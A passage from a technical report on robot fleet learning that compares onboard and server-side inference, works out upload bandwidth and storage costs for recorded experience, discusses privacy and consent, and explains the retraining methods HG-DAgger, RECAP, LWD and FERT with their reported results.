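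The penalty is smaller for a larger robot. Chiam and colleagues say that a humanoid carries about 2 kWh and uses a few hundred watts in normal motion, including 40 to 130 W for a Thor. A humanoid drawing 400 W, with 100 W of that going to its Thor, would run for five hours, or a little over six if a 25 W board for cameras and radio replaced the Thor. That extra hour may be worth having, but it is much less than Stretch gains. Replacing an Orin with a Thor hardly affects the battery; Pohland and colleagues found that the Thor used only slightly more power.

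Robots can't carry current data-centre GPUs. Each GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW, more than an entire humanoid uses, and needs liquid cooling. It would drain the humanoid's battery in little more than an hour.

### How many robots can share a GPU

The best argument against onboard inference is that a large GPU can serve several robots and run models that no robot could carry. Chiam and colleagues tested this with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that predicts video and derives the robot's movements from it. They estimate that one B300, a recent data-centre GPU, can serve seven robots. With seven, 99% of replies arrived within 1.16 seconds, and none missed the deadline.

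That estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The GPU is on site, with a round-trip latency of 10 ms.
- Each chunk contains 1.6 seconds of movement, so a request can spend up to 1.6 seconds on the network, in the queue and on the GPU.
- The GPU serves the robots one after another, because processing their requests together saves no time with this model.
- The model makes one refinement pass, at reduced numerical precision, without the special training that NVIDIA used to make a single pass work well.

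Because of the last assumption, Chiam and colleagues say the quality of the robot's work is unvalidated. They measured how fast a GPU can answer seven robots but did not show the robots doing useful work. If good results needed two passes, the GPU could probably serve only about half as many robots.

DreamZero runs too slowly on a Thor to be useful. Pohland and colleagues measured 19 seconds per inference on a Thor and 6 seconds on an A100, without the same optimisations. A robot running DreamZero on a Thor would stand still most of the time. This is a strong reason to use a server if the job needs a model like DreamZero, but many jobs may not.

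Sharing a GPU also saves materials only if enough robots use it. According to Chiam and colleagues, a shared GPU uses less advanced silicon per robot than a Thor in each robot once it serves more than about seven robots, and less memory once it serves more than about five. With DreamZero, a GPU serving seven robots only breaks even on silicon.

More robots can share a GPU when their policies are smaller. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that served 64 robots running eight different VLAs on a server with four GPUs, or 16 robots per GPU, with 98% of replies on time. At that rate, a robot that makes two requests a second would get 1,152 late replies out of 57,600 in an eight-hour day. Whether a late reply stalls the robot depends on how many movements it has left to carry out, so a system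 designer can't judge the system by the 98% figure alone.

In Pohland and colleagues' tests, an A100 processed four π0.5 requests together in 158 ms. That averages 40 ms per request, but each robot waits the full 158 ms, slightly longer than it would with its own Thor. One A100 could therefore replace four Thors without much loss of speed. Running other software on the same GPU is a bigger problem. Mapping software raised the policy's latency by 75% under one common scheduling method and by 230% under another. Reserving 90% of the GPU for the policy cut the increase to 3%, but each frame of the map then took more than three times as long.

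### Reasons to keep the policy onboard

A robot that depends on a server can work without it only until its current chunk of actions runs out, usually in a second or two at most. It then needs either a safe way to stop or a smaller onboard policy. Stopping is easy for an arm above a table but much harder for a robot in mid-stride.

Connections can also degrade without failing. When Pohland and colleagues had several robots send 50 megabits a second over one Wi-Fi network, the average round trip for another device rose to nearly 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms. Chiam and colleagues report that switching between Wi-Fi access points can briefly use up the whole latency budget. Onboard inference avoids these delays. It also prevents a server fault from stopping every robot at once, and lets a robot act without sending out images from inside someone's home.

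Several companies have built their models to fit on the robot's own computer. Figure runs its Helix model entirely on its humanoids. The robot maker 1X reports in *Developing NEO's AI Using NVIDIA's Robotics Platform* (2026) that it trains the models for its home robot NEO on data-centre GPUs and runs them on a Thor. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version of its VLA for local use. Physical Intelligence instead runs its 5-billion-parameter model, π0.7, on a single H100 away from the robot.

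A model fitted to the robot can only be as capable as the onboard chip allows. Chiam and colleagues expect NVIDIA and Google DeepMind to put most of the model on cloud GPUs, and builders of more specialised robots to start with onboard models. Their forecast depends on whether larger robot models turn out to be much better. Pohland and colleagues' result suggests that a Thor is already enough to run a 3-billion-parameter policy that handles stationary objects.

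### Cloud inference in the 96-robot experiment

The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* folded clothes, assembled stools and packed phones while their policy ran in the cloud. In the 96-robot run, 83% of the operations that returned actions took between 200 and 250 ms, and fewer than 1% took longer than a second. These times include waiting for data, computation and the network, so they do not show how much delay the distance caused. However, 95% of the operations that sent observations took less than 20 ms, which suggests that the network was not the main cause of the delay.

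Each chunk held one second of movement, so a reply after 250 ms could still arrive in time. The fleet also had a dedicated 30-gigabit link, which few shops or homes could match.

Central inference also let this fleet share GPUs among whichever robots were working. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out a task at any moment, because the others were waiting for an operator to reset the scene or were out of action. Onboard GPUs would therefore have sat idle about a third of the time.

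### Matching the location to the task

Before choosing a server, a designer should measure the delay of the whole chain while every robot is working, then compare the slowest replies with the deadline. If each robot sends 57,600 requests a day, even one late reply in 10,000 means about six late replies per robot per day. Privacy rules may require onboard inference even where the connection is good. The table below gives starting points based on the evidence so far.

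| Task | Fast, steady link to a server on site | Busy Wi-Fi, 5G or a nearby data centre | Slow or unreliable link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control, balance and emergency stops | Onboard | Onboard | Onboard |
| Catching, tracking and other fast reactions | Onboard, or a wired server after testing | Onboard | Onboard |
| Handling still objects with a small VLA | Server if battery life or sharing matters, otherwise onboard | Onboard, or a server with real-time chunking and a safe fallback | Onboard |
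| Handling objects with a model too large for the robot | Server | Server, if the slowest replies meet the deadline | Use a smaller onboard model |
| Planning and detailed mapping | Server | Server, while the robot continues with its last plan | Onboard, with a smaller model if necessary |

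## Choosing what experience to upload, and over what connection

A robot that uploads experience doesn't need a reply, whereas one that runs its policy on a server needs a reply to every image it sends, within the round-trip latency its task allows. If uploaded recordings arrive a day late, the robot keeps using its current policy, and only the next improvement is delayed.

Training data can wait longer than inference data, but there is more of it to upload. A robot can send one set of images per action chunk for inference, while training needs every recorded step, because any step can be the start of a training example. Training also needs the outcome of each attempt. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot's recording therefore stayed at the robot site until an operator had marked the episode as a success or a failure. The whole episode was then uploaded to the cluster in the background,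 through a separate queue from the inference images. If a robot crashed halfway through an episode, the fleet lost only that episode, and there was no partial recording to clean up in the cloud.

### The load from 96 robots

In the phone-packing run, each recorded step contained three colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours:

3 × 224 × 224 × 3 bytes ≈ 0.45 MB

A representative episode had about 3,500 steps, which makes 1.58 GB. Outside the lunch break, the fleet finished 24 episodes a minute:

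24 × 1.58 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 5 Gbps

The training upload took up about a sixth of the fleet's 30 Gbps link. Images sent for inference took up about 0.23 Gbps, less than a twentieth as much, assuming each of the 65 robots working at any moment requested one chunk a second.

The 5 Gbps figure assumes uncompressed images and episodes of equal size, which is only roughly true. At 30 steps a second, 3,500 steps last just under two minutes, but the median episode in the run lasted 3.2 minutes. If the robots recorded at full rate throughout, the load would be closer to 8 Gbps, which the link could also carry. More than 99% of uploads finished within two minutes, and each robot completed an episode only about every four minutes, so recordings did not pile up.

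Before upload, the robots' software shrank the camera images to π0's input size, discarding most of the image data. The head camera produces images of 400 × 640 pixels and each of the two wrist cameras 1,056 × 1,280, or 8.9 MB per step in total. Uploading the fleet's images at full size would have taken about 100 Gbps, more than three times the capacity of the link. Shrinking them took nothing away from the policy being trained, but the discarded detail can't be recovered if a future policy takes larger images.

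### From one site to a million homes

Few homes have a link close to 30 Gbps. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission set its broadband benchmark for uploads at 20 Mbps, and many connections are slower. At 20 Mbps, one uncompressed phone-packing episode would take over ten minutes to upload, and the robot would have finished two more by then.

Pohland and colleagues measured how much compressed video a two-armed robot produces with three cameras recording 640 × 480 pixels at 30 frames per second. Lossless compression, which preserves every pixel exactly, needed about 100 Mbps. H.264, a common video format that discards detail to save space, needed 12 Mbps at "high" quality and 6.5 Mbps at "good" quality. The table applies those rates to a robot that records for eight hours a day.

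| Video format | Rate | One robot, per day | Upload time at 20 Mbps | A million robots, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 664 Mbps | 2.4 TB | 11 days | 2,400 PB |
| Lossless | 100 Mbps | 360 GB | 40 hours | 360 PB |
| H.264, "high" | 12 Mbps | 43 GB | 4.8 hours | 43 PB |
| H.264, "good" | 6.5 Mbps | 23 GB | 2.6 hours | 23 PB |

If a home robot uploaded lossless video, its backlog would grow every day. With H.264 it could send everything overnight, even at 10 Mbps, although uploading 0.7 to 1.3 TB a month might exceed the data allowance on some plans.

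A million robots would send 23 to 43 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes each) a day, or 2 to 4 terabits a second arriving at the data centre if uploads were spread evenly over 24 hours. Cloud providers charge for storing data and again for each download, which often costs more than a month of storage. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robo-DM* that keeping 8.9 TB of robot data on Google Cloud costs $172 a month, and that every full download costs the host between $172 and $1,540. At that storage price, a single day of video from a million robots would cost $450,000 to $830,000 a month to store. After a year of keeping everything, the monthly bill would be roughly $160 to $300 per robot. A customer this large would negotiate a discount, but the cost would probably still be a problem.

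The training cluster couldn't use all the experience from a million robots, however good their connections were. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the 3-billion-parameter example model once on every step of one robot's day takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A million robots would require 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, about 11 times Epoch AI's estimate of the total compute used to train the largest 2025 manipulation model in its data. Uploading everything suits a hundred robots on one site, where it means the designer doesn't have to guess in advance what will be useful, but with a million robots someone has to choose what to upload.

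### What compression costs

Compression is the least drastic choice, since it keeps every episode. Pohland and colleagues tested its effect on their two-armed tape task. With lossless video, π0.5 succeeded in 80% of attempts. Both H.264 settings lowered that rate, and the team reports that compression reduced performance by nearly 20% in both manipulation and mapping. They made sure the network dropped no data, so missing frames can't explain the fall, but chance might. If they made 20 attempts per setting, as in their tests of onboard computers, a fall of 20 percentage points is four attempts, and a gap that large would appear about three times in ten even if compression did no harm.

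In their mapping experiment, a robot filmed a laboratory, and software used the video to build a map labelled with the objects it recognised. At full resolution and 15 frames a second, which took 20.3 Mbps, the software identified 59 distinct objects. The team then reduced the resolution, the frame rate or both, and counted how many of the 59 the software still found.

| Video sent | Rate | Objects still found |
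|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480, 10 frames a second | 13.7 Mbps | 91.5% |
| 640 × 480, 5 frames a second | 7.2 Mbps | 89.8% |
| 320 × 240, 15 frames a second | 5.4 Mbps | 84.7% |
| 640 × 480, 1 frame a second | 1.8 Mbps | 71.2% |
| 160 × 120, 15 frames a second | 1.7 Mbps | 81.4% |

At about 1.7 Mbps, small images at the full frame rate worked better than large images once a second. That is a reason to reduce resolution before dropping frames when the data rate has to be cut sharply, at least for mapping. Dropping frames has a further drawback for training that doesn't apply to mapping, since each missing frame removes a point at which a training example could start.

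All of these tests measured inference, and the effect on training could be smaller or larger. A live stream has to compress each frame almost immediately, whereas an upload can wait for slower and better compression. Chen and colleagues' software, for example, records everything raw and compresses it after collection. With a live stream, a policy that probably learned from clean images has to act on degraded ones, whereas a policy trained on compressed uploads learns from degraded images and then acts on clean ones. It may cope well, or it may never learn to use a detail, such as the edge of the tape, that compression has blurred out of every example.

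Chen and colleagues ran two tests of training on compressed data. In the first, they recorded 335 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a stuffed tiger in a bowl and compressed them 75-fold, from 5.8 GB to 77 MB. A policy trained on the compressed version succeeded in all 15 attempts, but that is too few to rule out a true success rate as low as about 80%. A soft toy on a table is also easy to grasp, and they report no comparison with a policy trained on the originals. In the second test, they fine-tuned Octo, a small general-purpose robot policy, on about 73,000 episodes from Google robots. Compression raised its prediction error on clean recordings by just under 3%, from 1.86 to 1.91. They didn't measure whether that increase caused more failed tasks.

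Heavy compression looks safe for coarse work, but its effect on precise work is unknown. A company could test that effect cheaply before building anything by training one policy on its existing recordings and another on compressed copies, then comparing the two on its hardest task.

Only the colour video needs this treatment. Sixteen joint and gripper readings at 30 steps a second come to about 55 MB in eight hours, so a robot can upload them in full for every episode, even when it deletes the video. For depth images, which record distances instead of colours, Chen and colleagues suggest lossless compression when the data needs full precision, but this saves much less space.

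### Uploading only some episodes

The next step is to leave some episodes out. *EXPLAINED*, from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, describes a manual version of this selection, in which engineers collect large logs and search them for places where the robot deviated for an unexpected reason. They can then add those cases to a training or test set. Selective upload moves part of that search onto the robot, which sends a recording only when triggered, usually by a failure, an intervention or an unfamiliar scene.

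Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of its episodes and uploads only the failures. The upload shrinks to a tenth, but the cluster can no longer tell whether failures are rare or common, and it has no recent successes to learn from. A small random sample fixes both problems. If the robot sends every failure and 5% of its successes, it uploads

10% + (5% × 90%) = 14.5%

of its episodes. With H.264 video that is about 3 to 6 GB a day, which takes between 20 and 45 minutes at 20 Mbps. About 69% of the uploaded episodes are failures, so anyone who counted them naively would conclude that the robot usually fails. Counting each success 20 times corrects the estimate. The same weights can stop training from treating failures as the normal state of the world, although a developer may want to overweight them on purpose.

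Which experience is worth uploading depends on how the cluster learns. The training method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* copies movements only from successful episodes. It uses at most three seconds from just before the end of each failed episode to search for similar moments in the successful ones. A fleet that uploaded only failures would leave this method with nothing to copy. An earlier stage of the same project trained the policy to copy only the movements people made while intervening to correct a robot.

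A clip cut too tightly around the interesting moment may also lose its value. When the 96-robot project's software found a relevant stretch in a successful episode, it normally added one second before and one second after. In a comparison using 16 robots, the trained policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts with those margins and 57.5% without them. The margins affected only how often training drew on each moment, because the complete episodes were still in the pool. Still, the result is a good reason for a robot to save more than the moment of failure, especially since storage on the robot is less of a constraint than the upload.

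An unfamiliar scene is harder to define than a failure. One approach is to turn each moment into a list of numbers, **z**, that summarises the images and the robot's posture, and to compare it with summaries **z**ⱼ of moments already in the pool:

novelty = the smallest distance between **z** and any **z**ⱼ

The robot saves the recording when the novelty exceeds a threshold. *Learning from Fleet Experience* calculates similar summaries in the cloud to match failures with successes, so the necessary techniques exist, though that project did not use them to filter uploads. This filter could save a recording because it shows a new tablecloth, which is probably useless, and miss a charging plug that sits one millimetre short of its socket, because it looks almost exactly like a plug that is fully in.

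Failure triggers find the mistakes that the robot detects or its owner notices, but a home robot has no operator to judge its episodes. If the robot misclassifies a failure as a success, the failure ends up in the 95% of apparent successes that it never uploads.

A large local buffer gives some protection against losing useful recordings. A 1 TB drive holds about 23 eight-hour days of video at 12 Mbps. The robot could send joint readings and small preview images for every episode, and the cluster could request the full recording later if an engineer found a fault or a complaint came in. The recording would be lost only if the robot had overwritten it before the request.

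### Sending it overnight or by hand

Waiting to upload recordings until the robot is charging and the household is asleep loses none of their content, but it delays learning, so the policy can improve at most about once a day. Sacra's *Robotics Shift to Data Flywheels* describes this schedule at the startup Dyna Robotics, which feeds sensor data from its robots into nightly model updates. A one-day delay hardly matters for a robot that will spend years in a home, but it would rule out learning during a three-hour training session like those in *SOP*.

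A faster radio doesn't necessarily get data to the training cluster sooner. Figure has given its Figure 03 humanoid a 10 Gbps millimetre-wave link so that the fleet can upload terabytes for training. At that speed a terabyte leaves the robot in 13 minutes, but a 20 Mbps home connection would then take more than four and a half days to send it to the cluster. The link is most useful in a factory or warehouse with fibre, or with a local server that can sort the recordings before sending any on.

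Where no fast connection is available, people carry disks. In *When one robot learns, every robot knows if they can communicate*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Krishnaswamy (2026) writes that the fastest way to transfer robot data is "still a person walking". A person who delivers a 10 TB disk in an hour achieves an average of 22 Gbps, and a courier who takes a full day achieves more than 900 Mbps. Sending the same data at 20 Mbps would take 46 days. A disk also has room for lossless video, which avoids the uncertainty about compression, although 28 robots recording losslessly would fill a 10 TB disk every day.

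The drawbacks are that somebody has to swap, label, encrypt and track the disks, and that a lost disk may contain weeks of footage from inside a customer's building. The method is reasonable for a few large sites or a first pilot, but impractical for a million homes.

### Sending model updates instead of recordings

Federated learning avoids uploading recordings at all. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2016 with phones in mind. Applied to a fleet, one round works like this:

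1. Every robot starts from the same checkpoint, with parameters θ.
2. Robot *k* trains its own copy on its *n*ₖ local examples, which changes the parameters by Δₖ.
3. It uploads Δₖ and keeps the recordings.
4. The cluster averages the changes, giving more weight to robots with more examples, and adds the average to θ:

θ_new = θ + Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) Δₖ

where *n* is the total number of examples across the fleet.

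Uploading model updates instead of video saves bandwidth only if the updates are infrequent or small. A 3-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is 6 GB, and so is a full set of changes to it. One full update a day would be a quarter to a seventh the size of the H.264 video in the table, but eight a day would exceed it. Robots could instead train a small add-on to a fixed model. An add-on with 1% as many parameters would need 60 MB per update, though it could not change the policy as freely.

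Computing is the heavier burden, since training once on every step takes the example robot about 45 times as much arithmetic as acting. Training also needs much more memory than inference, because the computer has to store extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. Federated learning therefore gives every robot the work that central training was meant to remove. A robot could spread the training over the night while it charges, or train on a small selection of steps, but the manufacturer would still have to buy a training computer for each robot.

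The cluster also doesn't receive the recordings, so engineers can't watch a failure to find its cause, correct a wrong label or train a new kind of policy on old experience. The search in *Learning from Fleet Experience* that matches one robot's failure with another robot's success would need a substitute, because no computer would hold both. Averaging also works worse when robots see very different things. If one home's robot only folds laundry and another's only loads a dishwasher, their changes may move the same parameters in opposite directions.

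Keeping the video at home doesn't guarantee privacy either. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct training images from the parameter changes those images caused. Averaging many robots' changes before anyone can inspect them makes this harder. Adding random noise also helps, but reduces accuracy somewhat. *SOP* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* both upload recordings, so the recent fleet results don't show how well a large VLA would learn from uploaded parameter changes instead.

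### Who may record, and who may train

The 96-robot run took place at a site the project controlled, but a robot in a home films people who didn't buy it, including children, guests and cleaners. The buyer can agree to terms of use, but not on behalf of a visitor.

Companies are already seeking footage from homes that have no robots in them. Understanding AI describes an offer by the startup Shift to clean any New York City apartment for free. The cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms. In that case the exchange was explicit, and the resident could turn it down. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to help build a training dataset for humanoids. If any filming takes place in occupied homes, the landlord's agreement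 can't replace the tenant's.

Filtering images on the robot leaves people with less to consent to. For four of its five tasks, the 96-robot project cropped the head camera's image to the area around the work. For arranging flowers, the crop kept 23% of the pixels. The project cropped images to help the policy, but cropping would also keep much of a living room out of the upload. It works better for an arm at a table than for a robot that walks around and needs to see the room. Blurring faces is another option, though a robot that hands objects to people may need to learn from where they are looking.

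In a factory, the recordings can reveal an unreleased product, the speed of a line or how individual employees work. Even a customer that owns every recording may have signed terms that let the robot's maker train on them, and a competitor's robots might then run the resulting policy. A contract therefore has to cover training separately from storage, and it should also cover what happens when a customer leaves. Deleting episodes from the pool is easy if the cluster has tracked where each came from, but removing their influence from a policy already trained on them generally means retraining from an earlier checkpoint.

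A company's promise not to train on customer data may not cover all its products. In *ROBOT PROGRAMMING MADE FASTER, EASIER, AND MORE ACCESSIBLE*, the industrial robot maker ABB says it does "not use any customer data for model evolution". It says this when describing an AI assistant that helps people program robots, and the promise doesn't clearly extend to policies that control them. Sacra nonetheless takes it as a contrast between ABB and startups that learn across all their deployments. When announcing its partnership with NVIDIA, ABB said that feedback from real-world data would continuously improve its simulations and foundation models, but it didn't specify whose data. A customer that wants to keep its recordings out of training should get that commitment in the contract for the robot itself.

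Refusals also reduce the data a fleet supplies. If one owner in ten agrees to share, a million robots supply only as much experience as 100,000 would, and 2 to 4 PB of video a day instead of 23 to 43. That is still far more than any experiment has used. The larger concern is that hospitals, defence suppliers and privacy-minded households may refuse more often than others, and their robots would then run a policy trained on very little data from places like theirs.

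## Retraining one shared policy on the fleet's experience

After a recording reaches the training cluster, the developer must decide what the policy should learn from it. A human demonstration is usually worth copying in full, but a robot's own attempt may contain two minutes of good work followed by a dropped phone. The robot's attempt normally has one label, success or failure, for the whole episode.

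The table lists four recent methods, roughly in order of how much human help they need.

| Method | What the policy learns from | Use of failed attempts | Human help while the robots practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | People's corrections | Usually none | Watching, correcting, labelling, resetting |
| RECAP | All recorded movements, marked as good or bad | Examples of what to avoid | Labelling, resetting, optional correcting |
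| LWD | A model's predictions of which movements lead to success | Training data for that model | Labelling, resetting, optional correcting |
| FERT | The robots' own successes | Clues to which successes to practise | Labelling, resetting |

All four work with flow policies such as π0, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action chunk. To teach a flow policy to copy a recorded chunk *A*, the cluster first blends it with random noise ε:

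*A*_α = (1 − α)*A* + αε

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. Given this blend, the camera images and joint positions *o*, and the instruction *g*, the policy predicts the direction *v* that leads from the clean chunk to the noise. Training reduces the squared error

‖*v*(*A*_α, α | *o*, *g*) − (ε − *A*)‖²

When the robot is working, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted direction backwards to reach usable movements. HG-DAgger and FERT change only which chunks go into the training calculation. RECAP adds an input to it, and LWD replaces its target.

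### HG-DAgger: copying people's corrections

The original DAgger needs an expert's answer for every situation the policy reaches, which is impractical for a robot that moves 30 times a second. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person decides when to step in. The version in *Learning from Fleet Experience* works like this:

1. The robot runs the current policy while an operator watches. The operator takes over when the robot needs correcting, then hands control back.
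2. If the episode succeeds, the cluster stores all of it and flags each step as the policy's or the person's.
3. The cluster trains only on chunks in which a person chose all 30 movements. It skips the first few starting points in each correction, because operators often hesitate or jerk the arm as they take control.
4. In each training batch, it ignores the examples with the largest errors.

The team added the last step after finding that 5% to 10% of examples had unusually large errors. They acknowledge that a large error doesn't prove the person did something wrong. It could also come from a situation the policy handles badly, and examples of those situations are the most useful for training it.

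HG-DAgger raised average success across five tasks from 36.3%, after training on demonstrations alone, to 81.0%, but it took a lot of human work. For packing phones, the pool held 978 successful episodes, and people controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded steps. At about 3,500 steps an episode, that is roughly 18 hours of human control, plus the time people spent watching.

The expert operators also made mistakes. When six of them packed phones entirely by remote control, they succeeded in 75% of attempts, and individual scores ranged from 5 to 19 out of 20. Amin and colleagues add that taking control disrupts the robot's motion and does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts for the rest.

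### RECAP: marking movements as good or bad

Amin and colleagues retrained their espresso-making robot with a method called RECAP. It estimates how much each movement helped, so the robot can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

A person labels the episode a success or a failure. Every step earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. In a successful episode, the rewards from any step onward therefore add up to minus the number of steps remaining.

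The cluster uses these totals to train a second model, the value function *V*, which looks at the camera images and predicts the total still to come. It can then calculate the advantage of the movements made over the next *N* steps:

advantage = (rewards over *N* steps) + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

Suppose the value function predicts 600 remaining steps before a movement and 500 after it, and the movement takes 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot had dropped the cup and the prediction had risen to 700, the advantage would be −150.

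The cluster marks a movement as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for the task, and as negative otherwise. It adds that mark to the policy's text input and trains on everything, good and bad, by minimising

−log π(*a* | *o*, *g*) − *c* log π(*a* | *I*, *o*, *g*)

where π is the probability the policy gives to the recorded movements *a*, *I* is the mark, and *c* balances the two terms. In practice, Amin and colleagues leave the mark out of some examples at random, so one model learns both versions. When the robot goes to work, its input always contains the positive mark, which asks for the kind of movement that earlier brought the task closer to completion.

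RECAP can work without corrections. Four robots folding T-shirts and shorts made 300 attempts in each of two rounds with nobody stepping in, and the number of items they folded per hour rose by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. The robots' output fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second.

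When people intervene, RECAP marks all their movements as positive. This assumes the corrections are good, which is doubtful if some operators succeed in only a quarter of their own attempts.

### LWD: predicting which movements lead to success

Wang and colleagues developed LWD (Learning While Deploying) at AgiBot. RECAP sorts recorded movements into two groups. LWD also estimates how to change a movement to improve it, which takes two extra models.

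The first is the critic, *Q*(*s*, *a*). It estimates how likely the robot is to succeed eventually if it carries out chunk *a* in situation *s*, with a small discount for delay. The second model learns a distribution of values: the whole range of scores that the critic gives to the chunks recorded in situations like *s*. The critic then learns from the target

*y* = *r* + γ^*H* × Quant_τ(*V*(*s*′))

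Here *r* is the reward during the chunk, which is 1 if the episode has just succeeded and 0 otherwise. *H* is the chunk's length of 30 steps, γ is a discount of 0.9999 per step, and *s*′ is the situation after the chunk. Quant_τ returns the value below which a fraction τ of the scores fall. Training reduces (*Q* − *y*)².

Suppose a robot has gripped a cocktail shaker badly. The critic gives a score of 0.2 to four of five recorded continuations, and 0.9 to the fifth, where the robot regrips the shaker first. The average is 0.34, which makes the situation look nearly hopeless. With τ near 0.9, as in LWD's online training, the target uses the higher score of 0.9, because the recordings contain a way to recover. Taking the best score among all imaginable movements would be riskier, since the critic may be badly wrong about movements that no robot has tried. LWD also lowers τ when the scores are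 widely spread, which makes the target more cautious where the estimates are less certain.

Each update carries the signal from a success back by one chunk. A three-minute task contains about 180 chunks, so this is slow at first. To speed it up, LWD uses a target computed over ten chunks when it trains on older recordings of long tasks, before the robots start practising.

The policy then shifts towards

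π_new(*a* | *s*) ∝ π_ref(*a* | *s*) × exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ)

where π_ref is a fixed policy that imitates demonstrations, and λ controls how strongly the critic's scores count. Movements that look unlike any demonstration stay improbable unless the critic scores them very highly.

It is hard to apply this formula directly to a flow policy, because calculating the probability of a chunk is expensive and sending the critic's signal back through every refinement pass is unstable. LWD uses a technique called Q-learning with adjoint matching. The cluster generates a chunk with the reference policy and calculates which small changes to it would raise the critic's score. It converts those changes into a correction *h* for each stage of refinement, then trains the new policy towards

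new direction = reference direction + *u*(1 − *u*)*h*

where *u* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished chunk. The cluster can train on each stage separately, using the same kind of squared error as in ordinary imitation.

Wang and colleagues tested LWD with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four were grocery restocking tasks, and the other four, which took three to five minutes each, were brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. One policy learned all eight during four hours of practice, which produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings.

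| Training method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD before practice | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD after practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues describe the last figure as an average success rate of 95%, but it mixes two kinds of score. A grocery episode either succeeded or failed. On the long tasks, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half marks for a step that was imperfect or needed a second try. If each of seven steps independently earned full marks or nothing, a score of 0.91 would mean that the robot finished all seven in about half of its attempts. The half marks make the actual share of drinks served hard to work out, but it was not necessarily 95%.

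LWD also had an advantage in data. Its older recordings included about 316 hours of past attempts and of people deliberately exploring failures, which the other methods did not get. HG-DAgger would have gained little from the failures, but RECAP could have learned from them. However, RECAP had two 60-hour rounds of practice and LWD had only one.

A test within LWD gives better evidence for using a distribution of values. When the team replaced the distribution with a single estimate and changed nothing else, the score on long tasks after practice was 0.78 instead of 0.91. Wang and colleagues point out that a failure late in making tea may result from a poor grasp much earlier. Copying corrections gives a policy no direct way to link the failure to the grasp.

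LWD, or reinforcement learning generally, may not be the best choice for every fleet. In *SOP*, HG-DAgger performed best, with success rates of 94% for restocking, 96% for folding laundry and 98% for assembling boxes. RECAP was furthest behind on restocking, where its value function had to estimate progress across a wide range of products. The team had also trained that function in advance and did not update it while the robots practised. For short tasks with many different objects, a few good corrections may be more useful than an unreliable estimate of progress.

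### FERT: using failures to choose which successes to practise

FERT, or failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning, is the algorithm behind what *Learning from Fleet Experience* calls Collective Experience Learning. After an initial period of HG-DAgger, people no longer correct the robots. The policy copies movements only from successful episodes, and failures determine which parts of them it practises most:

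1. An operator labels each episode. Successes go into a shared pool that keeps only recent recordings.
2. The cluster summarises every moment of the successes as a list of numbers, covering what the cameras saw and how the arms were positioned.
3. For each failure, it takes up to three seconds of recording, ending a third of a second before the episode did. That gap removes some of what happened after the task had already gone wrong.
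4. It searches every success for the most similar stretch, allowing for the successful robot having moved up to half as fast, and keeps the ten best matches.
5. It raises the priority of chunks in those stretches, so that training draws on them more often.

The priority of chunk *i* after the *n*th search is

*w*ᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ = ρ*w*ᵢ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ + Σ_R |chunk *i* ∩ *R*| / *H*

where each *R* is a retrieved stretch, the vertical bars count the steps it shares with the chunk, and *H* is the chunk's length. The factor ρ, normally 0.88, makes old priorities fade. The chance of choosing a chunk is its priority divided by the total for the whole pool.

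A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If it falls entirely inside a retrieved stretch, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while an unmatched chunk's priority falls to 0.44. The matched chunk is then about three times as likely as the unmatched one to appear in training. After ten more failures that match other chunks, its priority falls to 0.40. If many robots drop the lid while closing a phone box, the policy therefore keeps training on successful lid closings until that failure becomes less common.

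There is a mathematical reason to expect gains from copying successes even without the search. Let *J* be the policy's probability of success. Then

∇*J* = *J* × E[Σ ∇log π(*A* | *o*) | success]

The left side is the change in parameters that raises success fastest. The right side points in the same direction as the update from imitating the policy's own successful episodes. Imitating successes is therefore a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This equivalence holds for one small update on fresh recordings from the current policy, but a real run makes thousands of updates on a pool that includes older recordings.

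In the experiment, sixteen robots started with a policy that packed phones successfully in 79.2% of attempts. Training with failure-guided retrieval raised this to 86.7%, but copying successes without retrieval lowered it to 64.2%. Each figure comes from 120 attempts, so the difference between the two trained versions is very unlikely to be luck in testing. A fall as large as the one to 64.2% would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The rise to 86.7% is less certain because chance would produce a change that large about one time in eight.

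The fall may occur because successes come disproportionately from easy situations. If a robot often fails with a slightly bent lid, the pool contains few examples of bent lids. Uniform copying gives these examples little weight, and retrieval restores some of it.

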